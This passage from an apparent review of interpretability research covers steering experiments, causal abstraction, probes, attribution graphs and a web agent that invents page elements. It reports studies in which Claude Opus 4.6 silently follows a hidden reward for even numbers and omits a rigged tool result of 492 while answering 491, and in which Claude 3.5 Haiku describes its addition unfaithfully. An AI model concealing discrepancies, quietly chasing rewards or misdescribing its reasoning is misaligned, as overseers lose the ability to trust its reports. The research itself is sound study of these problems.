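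Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels whatever they have in common, which should include many of the reconstructor's mistakes. Dividing the difference by its length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ keeps only its direction. The strength $\alpha$ then sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation $h$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the added vector is half as long as $h$.

### From rabbit to mouse

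In the first test, Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has "to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model plans its rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description and added the resulting vector at that one position.

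At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. But the researchers count only about half the attempts as successful, and some of the text was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Even a clean result, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", no longer rhymes with "grab it"; the edit changed the ending without giving the model a new plan for the couplet.

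Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain the partial success with Opus. The plan could also be spread over several positions, or the reconstructor could be inaccurate.

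A simpler explanation for the mice is that the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector might make that word more likely anywhere, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

### From reward to penalty

The second test avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the standing instructions contain a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always answers with an odd number when the code is absent, but almost always with an even number when it is present, and never mentions the reward. The verbaliser's descriptions do mention the reward, most strongly at the code's closing bracket.

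Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at that bracket, so that even numbers brought a penalty. They averaged the vectors from five edited descriptions, added the average at the bracket only, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit left the mentions of odd and even numbers alone, so it can't have worked just by making a word in the answer more likely.

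The researchers conclude that the description captures what the model believes about the reward before it chooses a number. That is plausible, but the user had asked for an odd number, so the answers would also become odd if the vector merely made the model's information about the reward less clear, or made the model more likely to follow instructions. The comparison with a random vector rules out some of this, but a random vector may disturb the information about the reward much less. A more informative test would have the user ask for any number. A model that expected a penalty for even numbers should then choose odd ones, whereas a model that no longer had that information should return to its usual mixture of odd and even numbers.

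The share of even answers also changes with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the experiment through the public version of the model.

### What a successful edit proves

A description of an activation can be correct even if the model doesn't use the information described. An edit to the description that changes the model's behavior is better evidence that it does. If changing "reward" to "penalty" changes the answer, something in the edited content causally influences what the model does. Strictly, the influence comes from the vector reconstructed from the edited text, which may contain more than the edit. For example, a reconstructor given "mouse" and "cheese" could also add associations with children's verse.

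The evidence doesn't cover the rest of the description. The text about the rabbit also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about painting in a white jacket, but neither was in the prompt. The researchers left both in place and the edit still worked about half the time, so its success can't have depended on those details being true.

A description can also be incomplete even when an edit or instruction based on it works. The rule "Go south on red cells" changes how the maze agent learns, but it isn't enough to solve the maze. A failed edit is just as hard to interpret, because an edit based on a correct description can fail if it is applied at the wrong layer.

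An agent's response to a command shows even less about how it behaved before. If someone tells the engineer robot to clear rubble first and it does so, this shows only that the robot can follow that command. It may have been exploring first until then, or clearing rubble first all along.

People find side effects only if they look for them. In the number experiment, the researchers checked that the answers were still numbers, which wouldn't reveal whether the model had also become more cautious about other requests. Similarly, a site manager who has changed the engineer robot's priorities can check whether the change worked by counting how often it now clears rubble first. To find out what else changed, the manager has to run the robot where there is no rubble and compare its moves with those it made before.

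## Where simplified explanations mislead, and whether they still explain

People build simplified explanations from a sample of what an agent does or computes, so an explanation can fail when the agent meets something outside that sample. Similarly, a manager who compares the engineer robot's moves before and after an edit learns only about the situations compared. Several simplified explanations may also fit the same sample equally well.

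### New situations

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to match brackets. In a balanced sequence such as ([]){}, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. The networks learned from 200,000 balanced sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They were tested on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets.

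The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models. A transformer uses *attention* to bring information from earlier positions in a sequence to the current one. It computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current position and another called a *key* for each earlier one, then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. In these networks, the first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

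Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in several ways, then ran each simplified network and compared it with the original. One version kept only the four directions in which the queries and keys varied most. Another used *one-hot attention*, in which each position takes all its information from its best match.

| Test sequences | Original network | Four-dimensional version | One-hot version |
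|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always the same predictions | Close to the original |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Often different predictions | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Often different predictions | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The four-dimensional version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That may be enough for familiar sequences, but the network relies on finer distinctions for new ones. The researchers chose the four directions from 1,000 training sequences, so a more varied sample might have helped. But a method that keeps only the largest variations will drop a feature that varies very little, even if it matters a great deal.

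One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction. On deeply nested sequences, the original network sometimes picks out the right bracket but also takes in information from others, which spoils the prediction. The simplified network ignores the others, so anyone who judged the original by it would expect the original to handle deep nesting better than it does. When someone is deciding whether to trust an agent in a new setting, overestimating it is usually more dangerous than underestimating it.

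Both mistakes could happen with the engineer. The decision tree that Zhang and colleagues fitted to it includes tests for particular rooms, such as whether the engineer is in room (3, 0), so the tree gives little guidance about rooms outside the twenty-room grid. A written rule to explore every room would still apply there, so a manager who relied on the tree would underestimate the robot. If a neural network had instead learned to imitate Search, the sentence "it explores every room before it clears any rubble" could lead the manager to overestimate the robot, because the sentence covers buildings of any size and the network's training may not.

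Friedman and colleagues also tested larger transformers that predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention component at a time and measured how often the simplified network matched the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. They matched less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which weren't in the training data, than on Java. The difference was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code, which have to be predicted exactly. When they simplified one component that copies earlier text, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

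These networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so we can't tell from their experiments how large the problem is for a modern agent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites later studies in which other kinds of explanation failed to carry over to new settings. These explanations include sparse autoencoders and *circuits* (small sets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a task).

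### Several explanations for the same behaviour

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar results, and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate that can be uncertain or wrong.

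On this view, an explanation is a surrogate model for answering questions about a system. Before looking for the best one, researchers have to specify three things:

- $\mu$, which questions the explanation has to answer and how often each comes up
- $\mathcal{E}$, which explanations are admissible, such as decision trees of a certain size
- $D$, how to measure the error in an answer.

The expected error, or *risk*, of an explanation $e$ is then

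$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the system $\mathfrak{C}$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives.

In the simple case of fidelity, the questions are what the agent does in each recorded state, and the risk is the share of wrong answers. This risk is 0.09 for the three-state graph of the invented robot. The same graph could have a much higher risk for other questions, such as what the robot would do if its camera failed.

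A task is *identifiable* if only one admissible explanation has the lowest risk. "Why did the engineer move east?" isn't identifiable from that move alone, because "Search" and "Rescue" both predict it perfectly. If some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that do, but can't increase it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. *Underspecification* means that the evidence is compatible with different accounts of how the system works, as with the move east. Allowing only certain kinds of explanation, such as simple ones, can help. *Overdetermination* means that the system has several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. A preference for simplicity can then make the explanation worse.

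The paper proves this for a tiny system with two redundant pathways, which the engineer can illustrate. Suppose it clears rubble if its camera shows some or if the medic reports some by radio, and that in ordinary conditions both signals are always correct. If we switch off the radio, the robot behaves as before, so "it goes by its camera" seems to explain everything. If we switch off the camera instead, "it goes by the radio" seems to explain everything. False signals reveal the difference:

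| Explanation | Ordinary conditions | False camera image | False radio report |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes by its camera | Right | Right | Wrong |
| It goes by the radio | Right | Wrong | Right |
| It goes by either | Right | Right | Right |

In ordinary conditions all three explanations have a risk of zero, and a rule that favours the shortest would eliminate the only complete one and leave the other two tied, since they are equally short. Losing the complete explanation would matter to a manager who covered the camera to stop the robot clearing rubble, because the robot would carry on.

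This example is easy because we know which signals to fake. In a large network, the redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is still an open problem.

### Comparing with a random network

A cheap safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests giving copies of the network random weights and counting how many yield an explanation that fits at least as well as the real one. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the fit for the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the fits for $B$ random ones, the estimated probability of doing this well by chance is

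$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, none of which fits as well, this is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies the test to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

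The trained network may still contain and use this information. But much of it is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers, so a successful probe is weak evidence that training contributed to the result. In a third experiment, however, the last layers of a small trained language model represented the locations of places significantly more clearly than those of copies whose layers had random weights.

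Admoni and colleagues' summary of a randomly acting agent passed a similar test, but the test is easy to pass. It can rule out an explanation that describes a nonexistent mechanism. The camera and radio explanations would both pass, though, because each describes something the robot has.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. This resembles sound abstraction for planning agents, except that researchers usually test networks on examples instead of proving a general result. Their main tool is the *interchange intervention*, which replaces one intermediate value in a computation with the value computed from a different input.

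*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with addition. An algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might compute a "carry", which is 1 if the units add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64, which comes to 91, and 0 for 18 + 11. If we put the second carry into the first sum and leave everything else alone, the algorithm gives 81. Researchers then look for the part of the network's activations that represents the carry and make the same replacement there. If the network also answers 81, it has matched the algorithm on this pair of sums.

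Formally, let $b$ be the base input, $s$ the source of the replacement value, $N$ the network and $A$ the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$y_N^{\,s \to b} = y_A^{\,s \to b}$$

for every pair of inputs, where $y^{\,s \to b}$ is the output after the replacement. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of tested pairs for which this holds.

The method could also distinguish Search from Rescue if a neural network controlled the engineer. Suppose the engineer is in a room with rubble while other rooms are unexplored. We then replace the network's representation of "rooms left to explore" with the one it has after the engineer has explored every room. A Search engineer should now switch to clearing the rubble, whereas a Rescue engineer would have cleared it anyway.

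That representation is hard to find because networks often spread one piece of information over many activation values. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map* to gather it together. The map transforms an activation into another list of values of the same length. Researchers replace some entries in that list, then use the map's inverse to turn the result back into an activation. Most researchers restrict the map to linear transformations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

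Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every output can be produced from some activation in each layer. Roughly, an activation then identifies the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do next and pick an activation that leads to the same output. An explanation based on such a map attributes to the network computation that the map performs.

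A similar test on language models used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy rising roughly in step with the model's performance during training, though it was sometimes higher than that performance justified.

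The complicated maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. This suggests testing an alignment on inputs unlike those used to find it, a check that the four-dimensional bracket network also failed. The theorem still leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. Some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, so linear maps may miss real mechanisms, but nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

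Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines the two makes it look as though the subject's gender determines the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The researchers call this a *parasite feature* and found examples in real models.

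One of these was the carry in addition. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations couldn't find the carry in it, but slightly more flexible linear maps could, and replacing the value changed the answers as predicted. The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. They could also use the same information about the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal alone isn't conclusive.)

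Not everyone accepts that such cases are illusions. In 2023, Makelov and others described a related problem, in which an intervention controls a model's output through a normally inactive pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers the one pathway in Makelov et al.'s own toy network that everyone agrees is genuine. They add that a single computation can have several correct descriptions. For example, a network that computes $x - x + x$ copies its input, and one can attribute the copying to either the first $x$ or the last.

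This is a fair objection to calling every unexpected pathway an illusion, but it also weakens any claim that a successful intervention has found *the* explanation. Wu and colleagues themselves say that even perfect accuracy supports an algorithm only for the interventions tested. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) includes this limit by defining an abstraction relative to a stated set of environments and interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between two models under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

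### Whether an explanation can be wrong and still explain

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simplified explanations are always wrong, because a surrogate that was completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

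The 10% disagreement matters less if we know which moves it affects. Zhang and colleagues' system explains a move only when the tree agrees with the engineer, so every explanation comes from a tree that at least predicted the right action. This check isn't available for a move the engineer hasn't made yet, unless someone can query the policy for that move.

An explanation can leave things out and still be true. "The engineer never clears rubble while there are rooms left to explore" can be true of every move a Search engineer makes, although nobody could run the robot from that sentence. Rudin's argument applies to surrogates that have to stand in for the whole model, not to every true statement about it. Complete faithfulness is easy to achieve but useless because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit counts as an interpretation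 of itself.

Rudin's point about reasons is harder to answer. Suppose a model predicts from a person's age and criminal record whether police will arrest them again. In the data she discusses, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. Its explanation for a prediction might then be that the person is black, although the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a simpler model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. How COMPAS works is secret, so Rudin can say only that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal record.

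The same thing could happen with the engineer. If most of the rubble in a test building happened to be in the unexplored rooms, a surrogate could predict a Search engineer's moves fairly well from the rubble alone. The explanation "It went east because there is rubble to the east" would then have high fidelity but be false. Someone could expose the error by removing the rubble and seeing that the engineer still goes east, but not by collecting more moves from the same building.

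Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. This seems right for a policy graph that nobody has tested with interventions. If a robot removed rubble in 36 of the 40 decisions where it had some in view, reporting that count is a true summary, but it would take an experiment to show that the robot removed the rubble because it had some in view.

Rudin mainly recommends using models that people can understand directly. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes over 130 inputs. That is a good reason not to use COMPAS. In the engineer's case, too, a small decision tree could replace the neural network if it performed well enough. But Rudin's argument rests mostly on data with a modest number of meaningful features. A language-model agent that edits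 files and searches the web has no equivalent set of three rules, so its users can only have an imperfect explanation or go without one.

### Idealized explanations

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends imperfect explanations by comparing them with *idealizations*, the deliberate falsehoods that scientists use to simplify a theory. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law still helps people understand why heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure.

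Fleisher applies this to an objection like Rudin's, that a surrogate only rationalises what the original model did, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that a surrogate can give people adequate understanding even if its fidelity is imperfect and it computes its answers differently from the original model. In a talk, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, he describes surrogates as idealized representations of the original model, but says they serve as such only "when things go well".

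GPT-4 explained the Search engineer fairly well, usually identifying the strategy even when it named the wrong room. A reader who learned that the robot was exploring understood something true about it, even if they were wrong about which room it was heading for. The rubble explanation is no more complicated and might predict just as many moves, but it replaces the factor that affects the behaviour with one that doesn't. An idealization can distort the details and still explain behaviour, but it has to keep the factors on which the behaviour depends.

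A surrogate's errors also differ from those of the ideal gas law. Physicists chose the law's false assumptions and know that they matter mainly at high pressures and low temperatures. The errors in the engineer's decision tree were not chosen by anyone. The fitting algorithm left them wherever the tree lacked a useful test, and a user can't locate them from a fidelity score. A confabulated detail in a language model's explanation is even further from an idealization, because the reader has no warning that it is false. A surrogate would be more like the gas law if it came with a description of where it fails, which someone can produce by comparing it with the agent in many kinds of state. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that this description should include unfamiliar states.

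### Useful and deceptive distortions

Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem, since scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, have never had to be strictly true. She asks what separates a useful idealization from a deceptive explanation. Her example of a bad distortion is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the builders later removed the assumption.

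One difference is that people used the nitrogen model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, and the distortion changed the answer. The same assumption might have been harmless in a model of air quality right beside a motorway. Whether a distortion is acceptable therefore depends partly on the question the model is used to answer.

Whether a simplification misleads can depend on what the reader wants to know. For the invented robot with 100 logged decisions, "It clears rubble whenever it sees some" is false in 4 of 40 cases. A manager who wants to know how much rubble the robot will clear in a day can safely ignore those four. But suppose another manager is investigating why the robot left a victim under some rubble. If the robot walks past rubble when the medic is too far away to help, this manager needs to know about those four cases, and the sentence leaves them out.

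This makes reusing an explanation risky. The second manager may receive one that was checked for the first manager's question and not know that. We can't expect readers to notice the problem, since the people in Zhang and colleagues' study didn't reliably detect invented facts. An explanation should state the questions it has been tested for, much as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their questions.

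### The intentional stance

Many simplified explanations describe an agent's goals and beliefs, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this practice in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the *intentional stance* toward an object means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Most people predict a chess program's moves this way. The alternatives are the *design stance*, which relies on how the object is supposed to work, and the *physical stance*, which relies on its physical make-up.

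For Dennett, an object has beliefs and goals if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range of situations, even if it has no separate internal part for each belief. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argues that such patterns are real features of the world even when they have exceptions. Data contain a pattern if some description of them, including any exceptions, is shorter than a list of every item.

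We can apply this to the invented robot by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table shows roughly how many bits it takes to specify all 100 actions for someone who already knows the abstract state at each decision:

| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| A list of actions, with no pattern | 158 |
| Two states, "work remains" and "nothing left to do" | 111 |
| Two states, "rubble in view" and "no rubble in view" | 67 |
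| Three states | 42 |

These figures leave out the description of the graph itself, which matters less as the log gets longer. By this standard, all three graphs capture a real pattern, even the bad one that never predicts any rubble removal. Dennett accepts that people can reasonably prefer different patterns, with different numbers of exceptions. So an explanation can meet the standard without capturing the pattern a particular user needs.

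The search-and-rescue robots also show how the intentional stance can mislead. If we treat a rescue robot as rational, we expect it to follow the Rescue policy, which is probably why GPT-4 defaulted to that policy when a move fitted both. When the assumed goal predicts the robot's moves poorly, the remedy within Dennett's approach is to try another, such as exploring every room first. For the robots that follow a fixed pattern of movement, no goal predicts better than the pattern does. One should then switch to the design stance and say that the robot moves north and south because that is how it works.

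Dennett and Rudin would disagree about a surrogate that matched the engineer in every situation but reached its answers differently. If "it explores before it clears rubble" predicts both perfectly, Dennett would count it as true of both. Rudin would object to presenting the surrogate's calculations as the engineer's. These positions are compatible if the explanation describes only the goal. They conflict when someone uses the surrogate's tests to decide which part of the engineer to repair, because the engineer may have no part that performs those tests.

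## What mechanistic accounts add, and where they stop

People can repair part of an agent only if they know which parts it has. They can't learn this from a decision tree fitted to the agent's moves or from a sentence about its goals. Most of the mechanistic evidence about language models comes from probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

### Three tools

To train a *probe*, researchers collect activations from cases where they know the answer, such as whether an agent's next action turned out to be possible, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$. After that, an activation $h$ goes in and a probability comes out:

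$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The weights also define a direction, so researchers can push activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a question in advance. Researchers train it on a large number of activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few *features*:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all of them. An activation goes in and a short list of active features comes out. The features have numbers and no names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the method isn't free of theory, because it assumes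 that a network's concepts are sparse and add together in this simple way.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model got from a prompt to one particular output. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show estimates of how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output. Researchers often compute the graph on a *replacement model*, in which readable features replace some of the network's components. The graph is then a hypothesis about the original network, and researchers have to test it by altering the same features there.

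Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and altering the activation can make the model mistake one kind of input for another. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, correctly answers 95 when a user asks for 36 + 59. If the user then asks how it got the answer, it replies that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the sum and found that the model had used a different method.

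The graph shows parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out only the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model then combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1 from one column to the next.

The self-explanation describes the method that schools teach, which the model has presumably read about many times. It is plausible but unfaithful.

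For someone who only wants to predict the model's answers to small sums, "it adds the numbers" is enough, and both accounts agree with it. They may differ about mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, whereas a model whose rough estimate is off could end up at 85 or at 105. Errors in both directions would therefore favour the parallel paths. (This prediction follows from the graph, but it would need a test of its own.)

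The difference between the accounts matters more when someone wants to improve the model's arithmetic. A developer who believed the self-explanation would look for the part of the model that carries digits, which may not exist. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found carry information in it, but removing that information hardly affected the model's sums.

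An attribution graph covers only the prompt it came from, so a graph of one addition problem can't establish how the model adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues also say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a single run of Claude Opus 4.6 using two kinds of internal evidence. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model's standing instructions said that users couldn't see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. It reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

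Several explanations fit this behaviour. The model may have relied on its own arithmetic, failed to take in the tool's output, or tried to hide the discrepancy. A developer would respond differently to each.

The researchers started with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. Its descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer when it replied. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the mismatch rather than having planned to deceive.

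Because such descriptions often contain false claims, the researchers then built an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both this early answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the early answer. This supports the first explanation and counts against the idea that the model never took in the tool's output.

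The graph explains where 491 came from better than it explains why the model didn't mention 492. A model could draw on its early answer whether it was confident or concealing something. Telling the model that users can see the tool's output would help distinguish these possibilities. If it then mentioned the discrepancy, concealment would become more likely. Giving the model a problem too hard to solve before calling the tool would test the explanation of where 491 came from, because the model would have no early answer to return to.

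Both experiments need only the model's replies, so they take much less effort than producing another graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend using verbal descriptions to generate hypotheses easily, then checking them with more demanding methods.

### A web agent that invents page elements

Each of those two cases concerns a single answer to a short problem. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent working on live websites. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. At each step, it received a description of the page and a list of possible actions, with an instruction to choose only from the list.

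Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions named page elements that weren't available. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list of available elements, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

One simplified explanation is that the agent decides what it would like to do and assumes that the page allows it. The most common invented elements had names such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find". Aghzal and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into the most likely word. In the later layers, the same general words appeared even when the page had no such element, sometimes with the Chinese word for "search" first, which fits this explanation.

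A developer can learn from the explanation what sort of error to expect. The researchers also wanted to know which parts of the network caused the error and whether they could use those parts to prevent it.

They first trained probes to predict whether the next action would be invalid. They measured success by *AUC*, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random invalid action than to a random valid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best probe reached 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the network already contains information that predicts the error. But the probe may partly be detecting pages where the error is likely, rather than a decision the model has already made.

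Steering gave better evidence of a cause. The best direction came from a probe at a later position, where the model starts to specify the page element. Pushing the activations along this direction made 85% of invalid actions valid and 7% of valid actions invalid. About a third of actions were invalid to begin with, so this would leave roughly one in ten invalid. Doubling the push made none of the invalid actions valid and made 97% of the valid ones invalid.

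The 85% is also less certain than it sounds. The reported percentages are consistent with a test on 41 invalid and 129 valid actions, and an action counted as "fixed" if it was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

More seriously, the direction depended on the layout of the prompt. The original prompts listed the actions in JSON, a format for structured data. When the researchers used a numbered list instead, the same push fixed only 58% of invalid actions. The direction evidently captured something about the format as well as whatever leads to the error.

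Adjusting individual components worked much less well. Each layer of the network has several attention units, called *heads*, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each position on its own. Earlier research had reduced another kind of made-up output by amplifying certain heads and weakening certain feed-forward parts. Aghzal and colleagues tried dozens of such combinations. The best one fixed 8.9% of invalid actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones.

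They had no success with a sparse autoencoder either. The features that best separated invalid from valid actions mostly favoured words unrelated to the error, perhaps because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text and not on agents at work. But they tried only one autoencoder, at layer 27, whereas the direction that worked best for steering was at layer 17.

### Why agents are hard to take apart

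Methods for finding circuits rely on the assumption, which Aghzal and colleagues call *localizability*, that a few components and a few positions in the input account for the behaviour and are the same in every example. This is reasonable for grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", changing "keys" to "key" should change "are" to "is", and one can follow the effect of that word through the network.

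For the web agent, no single component seemed to account for much of the error. Amplifying one feed-forward part tenfold made the agent name elements that weren't there, but the names were strings of nonsense, while its natural errors were well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The amplification had therefore caused a different fault from the one under study.

The researchers had similar trouble with the input. They took cases where the agent wrote "Search", scrambled part of the prompt and measured the new probability of that word. The probability fell to 0.33 when they scrambled the action list, but stayed at 0.67 or higher when they scrambled the task description or the start of the element's name. So the list influences the choice of "Search", even though the chosen element isn't on the list.

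That still doesn't identify what about the list matters. In a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, replacing the tower with the Colosseum changes the answer from Paris to Rome. There is no obvious equivalent swap for a long list of links and buttons. The relevant part of the input also varies from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so it could copy the name from its own history when the list was scrambled.

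Causal tests also assume *stationarity*, meaning that the situation stays comparable from one step to the next. For example, swapping activations between two runs is informative only if their inputs differ in a single respect. But every action an agent takes changes the page and lengthens the history, both of which are part of its input.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct matching pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and running the agent again. Only 38% of these changes led to an invalid action. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same element 28% of the time, and the pages they reached shared about half their words. Swapping activations at that stage would mix the effect of deleting the action with the effects of everything else that had changed.

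This is less of a problem when explaining a single decision, because one can save the prompt at that step and rerun it as often as necessary. It becomes serious when the cause lies several steps back. The study also doesn't show that every mechanistic method would fail, because it didn't include an attribution graph, which can follow many features at once.

A much simpler way to stop these errors is to have the scaffold check each action against the list and ask the model to choose again if the action isn't there. Because an invalid action is by definition one that isn't on the list, this check would catch every such error in any prompt format, but it wouldn't explain why the model makes them.

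### Looking for the step that went wrong

If the cause lies several steps back, the agent's log may be a better place to look than its activations. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compare diagnosis from logs with *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. (Despite the similar name, this is a separate method from attribution graphs, because it scores the inputs without tracing the steps between them and the output.)

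Feature attribution works well on simple tasks. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. Small changes to the text hardly altered the ranking of the most important words, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an unchanged ranking. For a small neural network doing the same task, the correlation was 0.61.

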